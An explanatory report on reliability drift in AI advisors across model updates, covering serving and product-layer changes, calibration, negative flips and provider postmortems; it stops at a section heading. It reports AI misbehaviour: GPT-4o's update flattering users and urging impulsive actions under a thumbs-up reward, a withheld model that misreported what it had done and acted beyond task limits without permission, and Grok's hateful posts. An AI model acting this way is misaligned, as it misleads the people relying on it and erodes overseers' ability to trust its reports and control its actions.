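# Detecting Reliability Drift in AI Advisors Across Model Versions and Updates

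## What is reliability drift in an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is an AI system whose answers a person or institution uses to make decisions. People come to trust an advisor based on its record, but the company that runs it can change it while they are still compiling that record. Reliability drift is a change over time, for better or worse, in how much people should rely on the advisor's answers. If the advisor becomes less reliable at a task after an update, the change is a regression, a term software engineers already used for anything that stops working in a new version.

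Suppose a hospital pharmacist starts asking an AI advisor about doses and drug interactions in the spring. She checks the first 200 answers against her reference books and records 170 as right and 30 as wrong. By autumn she checks only the answers where the model sounds unsure. Then she learns that the provider updated the model some weeks ago. How far can she still rely on her record?

The record is still a good one for the old version. It applies to the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike on the questions she asks, and she cannot tell from the record how alike they are. But she still has the 200 questions with known answers, and she can ask the new version those.

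### What can change beneath one name

An AI advisor runs on a model whose weights, billions of numbers learned in training, govern how it responds. A provider can train the weights further without changing the name. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to recognize signs of emotional distress, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A model's answers can also change without new training when a provider changes the software or hardware that runs its weights. The provider may quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster and costs less, or move it to other chips. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites measurements in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues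 (2026) point out that an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves a model to other software, can stay available and fast through all such changes. In December 2025, their monitoring system flagged a change in a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Other changes come from bugs. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on September 25, 2026, the company fixed one that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

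One product name may also cover several models, with software called a router picking which one answers each message. ChatGPT's router has overridden the user's choice of model in conversations that show acute distress. Since March 2026, paying users who use up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking have gotten the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead. A pharmacist on such a plan could get advice from one model in the morning and from a smaller one at the end of a busy day.

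The product layer is closest to the user. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), memory, tools and default settings. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's personality to make the model more conversational. The same month it shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's default reasoning time because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until February 4.

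### Snapshots and aliases

Software developers can protect themselves from part of this drift by pinning, which means calling a snapshot instead of an alias. A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider says it will keep unchanged. An alias is a name that the provider points at whatever version is newest.

OpenAI switched its alias chat-latest to a new model on August 6, 2026, and again on October 7. Google swaps the model behind gemini-flash-latest at every release, with two weeks' notice by email. It recommends that most finished applications call a specific stable model, such as gemini-3.5-flash. Google says stable models "usually don't change".

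A model name's format doesn't reliably show whether the name is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot.

Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but it fixes the rest of the system less reliably. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but warns that the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter the model's behavior slightly. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, similarly wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company never silently changes the models it offers to developers, with the explicit exception of one named alias.

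A pharmacist who uses ChatGPT has weaker protection. In a Hacker News discussion in the summer of 2026, a commenter writing as OpenAI staff said that the company sometimes updates ChatGPT's models without renaming them, to avoid exhausting people with small changes. The motive is reasonable, but the practice lets the company decide which changes are small. A change in tone that hardly matters to most users may matter to someone who judges the model's confidence by its tone.

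### The parts of reliability

"Reliable" covers several properties, and an update can improve some and worsen others. The figures below are invented for a case in which the pharmacist asks both versions her 200 questions, plus 20 that nobody could answer without more facts about the patient, and has them state their confidence each time.

| Part of reliability | What she counts | Old version | New version |
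|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers | 170 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Calibration | Errors among answers given with 98% confidence | 3 of 140 | 20 of 200 |
| Resistance to pressure | Right answers that survive a mistaken objection from her | 153 of 170 | 126 of 180 |
| Consistency | Questions that get the same answer in three different wordings | 160 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Knowing when to decline | Unanswerable questions that the model declines | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

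The new version is more accurate but more dangerous for this pharmacist, because it is less well calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The old version gave 140 answers at 98% confidence, and three were wrong, about as many as that confidence level implies. It gave the other 60 with low confidence, and 27 of those were wrong. The pharmacist looks up every low-confidence answer, so she caught those 27 errors and acted on only three. The new version gives all 200 answers at 98% confidence, and 20 are wrong. She acts on all 20 errors because she no longer looks anything up.

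Resistance to pressure is the opposite of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If she wrongly objects to every right answer, she ends up with 153 right answers from the old version and 126 from the new one, even though the new version is more accurate. A fair test must also include correct objections, because a model that never gives in to them is no better as an advisor. Consistent answers aren't necessarily right either, since a model can give the same wrong answer to all three wordings of a question.

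Declining to answer conflicts with accuracy more directly. On a test that gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I can't tell without the patient's kidney function", guessing can only raise the score. But a model that declines too readily withholds answers it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, therefore aims to raise the rate of correct refusals on unanswerable inputs while limiting the loss of previously correct answers, and tracks both.

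### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A version often gives different answers to the same question, although all these counts assume it has only one. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, can make two replies differ even if the provider has changed nothing.

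A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token in its reply. Users can't always change it; GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts no custom temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but in practice replies still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.

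Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its software splits up the long sums inside the model. Because batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, a busy server may compute slightly different token scores for the same question than a quiet one. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

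To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that the standard version finished in 26. *Same Request, Different Answer* examines a cause other than load. The server reuses stored work from earlier requests, so answers can differ even when requests are sent strictly one at a time.

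Both birthplaces are correct, so different text doesn't necessarily mean a different judgment. But a near-tie can also occur between "safe to combine" and "avoid". If an unchanged model gets a question right 95% of the time, with each attempt independent, and the pharmacist asks it on 20 working days, the chance that she sees at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single answer, whether odd or good, is therefore not enough to tell whether an update has made the model less reliable.

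Asking a model the same question several times helps measure its reliability. OpenAI's "4/4 reliability" score for o3-pro counts a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly on all four attempts. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt, would pass about 66% of them.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. *Positive-Congruent Training*, by Yan, Xiong and colleagues, defined the term for image classifiers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives examples from two Qwen language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model answered "blue whale", which the test counts as correct, and the newer one answered "howler monkey". On a word problem about a teacher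 with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, the older model gave the correct answer, 7,425. The newer one gave 2,925, which is the result of counting the classes for one weekday instead of five.

For the pharmacist's 200 questions the comparison might come out like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 162 | 8 (negative flips) |
| **Old version wrong** | 18 (positive flips) | 12 |

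The change in accuracy is the positive flips minus the negative ones: 18 − 8 = 10 questions, or five percentage points. If a provider publishes only the average accuracy, readers can't tell this result from 10 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 30 positive and 20 negative.

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives 8/200, or 4%. Sheng and Lu divide by the questions that the old version got right, which gives 8/170, or 4.7%. Yan and colleagues also compare the rate with the one expected if the two versions made mistakes independently. Here that would mean 170 × 20/200 = 17 negative flips, more than twice the 8 observed.

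Two versions of a model can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers on individual cases. Yan and colleagues describe two copies of an image model that differed only in their random starting point. Both were right on 78.3% of test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. Among language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong after an update, when the update's overall gain was smaller.

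Some apparent flips come from the randomness described above. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each of 20 of the pharmacist's questions correctly, running the unchanged version twice will produce about five negative flips and five positive ones. She needs to know how much the old version's answers varied between runs before she blames the update for all eight flips.

The real flips may also be concentrated in one type of question. Suppose 40 of the 200 questions concern doses for patients with failing kidneys, and these include six of the eight negative flips but only one positive flip. The old version answered 36 of the 40 correctly, and the new one answers 31 correctly. Accuracy over all 200 questions rises from 85% to 90%, but for a pharmacist in a dialysis unit who asks about these doses, it falls from 90% to 77.5%.

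### Three questions

The pharmacist's worry about her record thus divides into three questions, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. **Did the model change?** She can investigate this without knowing a single right answer, by comparing samples of its output from before and after. Statisticians call this change detection.
2. **Did it get worse?** For this she needs correct answers to compare against, and a decision about which part of reliability she means.
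3. **Did it get worse at what this user relies on?** Here only her own kind of question will do, weighted by what a mistake would cost and by which answers she no longer checks.

Answering yes to one of these questions does little to settle the next. OpenAI's repair in September improved two models, but it mattered little to a customer who sends them only text. In the dialysis unit, the answers to the first and third questions are yes, but the answer to the second, judged by average accuracy, is no. The third answer can be yes even when the first is no. If a regulator revises the safe dose of a drug, a pinned snapshot with no access to newer information will keep recommending the old dose, so its advice on that drug becomes worse even though the model hasn't changed.

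## Which updates have providers admitted made their models worse?

Outsiders can sometimes show that a model's answers have changed, but usually only the provider can find out why. Between April 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly explained a series of faults that made their models worse, or at least stranger. The faults came from training, the software and hardware that run the weights, and the product layer. In almost every case that reached users, they complained before the provider's own tests detected a problem.

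### Training: GPT-4o learns to please

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

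Adding a training signal can reverse what a model learns, even if nobody intends to reward sycophancy. In an invented example, the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favors candor. If the thumbs-up signal makes up 40% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training favors flattery. OpenAI believes something like this happened when its changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But it called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

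OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before launch. Its offline evaluations, fixed test sets for areas such as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Finally, staff who know the models well tested the new version informally by talking to it, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

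One measure in the A/B test was the thumbs-up rate, and OpenAI had just started training the model on thumbs-ups. A model trained to earn them will tend to earn more of them whether or not its advice has improved, so the test was a poor check on that change, and testing with more users wouldn't have fixed this.

OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, even though a few experienced testers were uneasy, and later called this "the wrong call". It monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

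OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. People who relied on ChatGPT for advice therefore had no reason to be more skeptical of its answers that week. The company also said it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The regression was much worse for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than for someone checking a spreadsheet formula.

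OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account added commitments about launches. OpenAI said that it would:

- test for sycophancy before deployment
- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good
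- let some volunteers try certain updates early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

OpenAI has kept the last promise at least in part. Its release notes for January 2026 covered changes as small as a rewritten personality prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant, but people outside the company can't tell whether the notes are complete.

A reward signal later caused a much sillier drift in OpenAI's models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors starting with GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of the creatures asked the team to include them. The team found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since GPT-5.1's launch. They didn't find this alarming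 and didn't investigate further until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed a bigger increase.

ChatGPT then offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other answers. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. Some of the model's own answers mentioning goblins had gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

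OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI worked around this in Codex, its coding tool, by instructing the model not to mention the creatures.

OpenAI reported no loss of accuracy from any of this, so it is a clear case of a changed model but not of a worse advisor. The mechanism is still worrying, because a reward applied to one rarely used setting altered the model's behavior in the others, and the change outlived the version in which it began. Mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone thinks to look for them. A slight tendency to recommend the more expensive of two treatments could spread in the same way, and a word search would not detect it.

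### Serving: three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's Claude models intermittently gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate bugs that overlapped in time in the systems that ran the models.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. From August 5, about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests were affected and got worse answers. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which accidentally raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

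The average understates how badly some users were affected, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a message had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. At the original rate of 0.8%, if the system chose a server afresh for every message, a user who sent 100 messages would have about a 55% chance of at least one bad answer, but would rarely get more than two or three. If it kept each user on one server, one user in 125 would get only bad answers and the rest would get none. Claude's routing was somewhere in between, which helps explain why some users insisted that Claude had become much worse while others saw nothing wrong.

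The second bug, introduced on August 25, was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

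The third was in sampling, the random choice of each token. Before choosing, Claude's software discards all but the most probable tokens, which together usually make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. To save time, it used an approximate method to find these tokens. The method was supposed to make errors only among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote this part of the code, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chips.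 Without the workaround, the approximate method could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

This bug was unusually hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on a debugging tool could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and later found that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. The company could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted slightly slower service.

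Anthropic's routine checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers. The company said it also releases changes to small "canary" groups first, to catch faults before they reach everyone. None of this revealed the problem. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark that counts finished tasks will miss an error that the model then repairs, but the model has no chance to repair an error when someone asks a single question and acts on the answer.

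Users noticed the drop in quality first. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that by late August, developers were sharing examples of bad output on Reddit, X and YouTube, and some suspected Anthropic of throttling the models or secretly swapping them. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand. Its engineers had trouble investigating the complaints because its privacy rules limit their access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints surged on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

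The first bug lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and the fix took until September 18 to reach every platform. Anthropic's own dates vary slightly between documents. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page Anthropic updated during the investigation, dates the trouble with Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. According to the postmortem, Anthropic deployed the faulty code on August 25 and removed it from Haiku 3.5 on September 4. An outsider matching a run of odd answers to a known fault would have to allow for a day's error at each end.

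Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for tracing complaints, and added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and thought Anthropic was relying more on evaluations instead. His criticism has some merit for the compiler bug, since a unit test could check that the most probable token is not dropped without anyone judging the quality of Claude's writing, but that test would not have helped with the misrouted requests.

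### Codex: many complaints, no single cause

After OpenAI launched gpt-5-codex on September 15, 2025, more and more users said that Codex was performing worse. The company's usage figures and its staff's own experience showed no obvious problem, but it assigned a group of engineers to spend a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that they had found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline.

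One problem was with hardware, where engineers ran the same evaluations on each type of machine and saw slightly worse results on some older ones, which they took out of service. Another was a bug that sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. This closely resembled the Thai and Chinese characters that had appeared in Claude's output, but it had a different cause, a fault in the code that forces output into a required format. A user who sees a few words of Korean in an English answer can therefore notice the problem but can't identify its cause.

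Some of the decline may have come from how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex has the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. In evaluations, performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. A user whose sessions grew longer that autumn could therefore have gotten worse answers in late October than in September from the same model.

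The investigation team also concluded that two extra newline characters in the text the model received made no difference to performance, and that changes to the prompts over the previous two months hadn't caused a regression. OpenAI promised a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use, and moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers.

OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch), a developer traces a regression to a security feature that ran every time the Codex program started. The first affected release came out on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with benchmarks and steps for reproducing it. OpenAI's engineers had looked hard and in good faith but still missed this fault, so their failure to find a single large cause was weak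 evidence that the remaining complaints were imaginary.

### The product layer: Claude Code and Grok

Anthropic's promises of September 2025 mostly concerned the systems that run its models. The next regressions it admitted came from Claude Code, a product built on those models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made answers worse for people using Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

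On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Models generally do better when they reason for longer, but at the high setting Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and gave slightly worse results on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon began saying that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, so on April 7 the company restored it to high.

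Anthropic had measured the loss in quality and judged the gain in speed worth it, but its customers disagreed. OpenAI made a similar judgment about what users wanted when it chose to cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's default reasoning time that January. A provider can measure average quality and speed quite well and still not know how long one group of users would wait for a better answer.

The second change, on March 26, introduced a bug. During a session, Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can check why it made a particular edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour away, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program also deleted it on every later turn, so the model carried on working but kept losing track of its reasons. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself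 and chose odd tools. The bug probably also made their usage allowance run out faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests.

The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which the tests didn't recreate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on April 10. They later had Claude review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

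The third change was a line in the system prompt asking for no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it when it released Opus 4.7 on April 16, because the model tended to be wordy. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. While investigating the other complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. They found that the instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

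Anthropic didn't name that evaluation or give its size. When a company runs many evaluations, one may drop by chance, though a drop of the same size in two models is somewhat more convincing. A drop this small would also be hard to notice by using the product. A loss of three percentage points would mean six more wrong answers on the pharmacist's 200 questions, or one extra error every three or four days if she asked ten questions a day.

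The three changes started and ended at different times and affected different users, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, before it had made two of the three changes. It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, much as OpenAI had done with Codex. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately, and to release changes more gradually if they might make the model less intelligent. It reset all subscribers' usage limits. According to InfoQ (2026), Hacker News commenters reacted heatedly, though some gave Anthropic credit for such a detailed account.

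The 2025 problems with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also came from the product layer. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the bot around the clock. Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the underlying language model itself. The update was live for 16 hours and included instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people.

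### A regression that OpenAI caught

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less prone to laziness, but it had become worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

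Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and getting it to persist when the task becomes difficult. The same training could plausibly make a model both more persistent and more likely to exceed those limits. For someone who relies on an advisor to check a source, a model that works harder but sometimes falsely reports having checked may well be worse than one that does less work.

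The decision differs from the one OpenAI made about GPT-4o. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had mostly used its deception evaluations to track progress, not to stop launches. Sixteen months later, it canceled a launch partly because of deception. This fits its promise to treat behavior as a reason to block a launch, although one canceled model can't show how consistently OpenAI applies that rule.

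### How the cases compare

Providers often publish when they fixed a fault but not when they first recognized it. An "at most" figure in the table is the number of days from the change to the first fix for the affected model, so the provider recognized the fault earlier.

| Case | Layer changed | Days to detection | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Training | 2–3 | Early usage and user feedback |
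| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Less than 1 | Public posts |
| Grok, July 2025 | System prompt and surrounding software | Less than 1 | Public posts |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Serving | At most 30 | User complaints |
| Claude corrupted text, August 2025 | Serving | At most 8 | User complaints |
| Claude token selection, August 2025 | Serving | At most 10 for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | User complaints, then engineers' checks |
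| Codex, several small faults, autumn 2025 | Serving and product | Not published | User complaints, then tests on live systems |
| Codex startup fault, October 2025 | Product | 99 | One developer's investigation |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Training | Less than 30; cause found months later | User complaints and a researcher's hunch |
| Claude Code, lower effort, March 2026 | Product settings | Loss known before release | Provider's tests; complaints led to the reversal |
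| Claude Code, lost reasoning, March 2026 | Product | At most 15 | User complaints |
| Claude Code, length limit, April 2026 | System prompt | At most 4 | Wider tests during an investigation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Training | Before release | Provider's checks |

The faults discovered fastest were those that many people could see in a single answer, such as Grok's remarks and GPT-4o's flattery. The misrouting at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, and its effects looked like ordinary mistakes. The length limit is an exception, because it was subtle but Anthropic still found it within four days. Engineers were running extra tests at the time because of complaints about other faults, and without those complaints the limit might have stayed in place much longer.

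Whether pinning could have helped also depended on which layer changed. A developer who called a pinned snapshot directly would have avoided both the changes to Claude Code and any newly trained version. Pinning did not protect against the August 2025 bugs, because they degraded whatever version of Claude the affected servers were running.

Except for the Codex startup fault, which a developer documented, this sample contains only faults that providers found, or that someone reported to them, and that they chose to explain. It therefore can't show how often updates make models worse. The many user complaints in the last column also don't show that providers' tests usually fail, because companies rarely publicize the regressions that their tests catch before release. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because OpenAI had already planned its launch. The sample also makes open companies look bad.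 Anthropic fills six rows partly because it published two unusually detailed accounts, while a provider that published nothing would have no rows.

The table is also skewed toward programming. Most of the detailed cases come from programmers, who often find out within minutes whether an answer works because they run the code. The pharmacist doesn't get such quick feedback. If an update made a model slightly more likely to recommend too high a dose for patients with failing kidneys, its answers could remain fluent, polite and free of Thai characters, and it might be months before anyone had a reason to complain.

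## How much do answers change from one model version to the next?

Researchers can measure change without the providers' help by asking two versions of a model the same questions and comparing the answers. They have found that individual answers change much more than average scores do, and that a newer version isn't always a better advisor.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The press soon reported these figures, for instance in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without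 editing and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to both tests in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the math test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime and the June version almost always called them composite. They thought neither version was doing the arithmetic. The March version would list possible divisors, then say that none worked without trying any. On the programming problems, the June version had added text around its code, including the quotation marks that chat windows use to format it, and the test counted this as a failure even if the code was correct.

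Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the full set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The June version nearly did this, calling 99.7% of the numbers composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The two tests used different composites, which helps explain how the March version could score 84% on Chen and colleagues' test but only guess "prime" on Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half are even, and the March version could identify even numbers as composite.

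The prompt told the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 no longer did, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage came from reasoning that the June version no longer wrote out. This was a large change in behavior, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training, can suppress a behavior that the model can still produce if the user words the prompt differently.

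After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from GPT-4's programming answers, the pass rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version. The update therefore made GPT-4 worse for a company whose software ran the model's output directly, but better for a programmer who copied the code out by hand.

Two of the less famous results are more relevant to advice. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips (right answers that became wrong) must outnumber positive ones by 4.2% of the questions, and the two together can't exceed 12.2%, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions were negative flips. Some of these may be ordinary variation between runs.

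Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the two versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed, while two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% in March and 7.0% in June. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June.

### How many right answers an update loses

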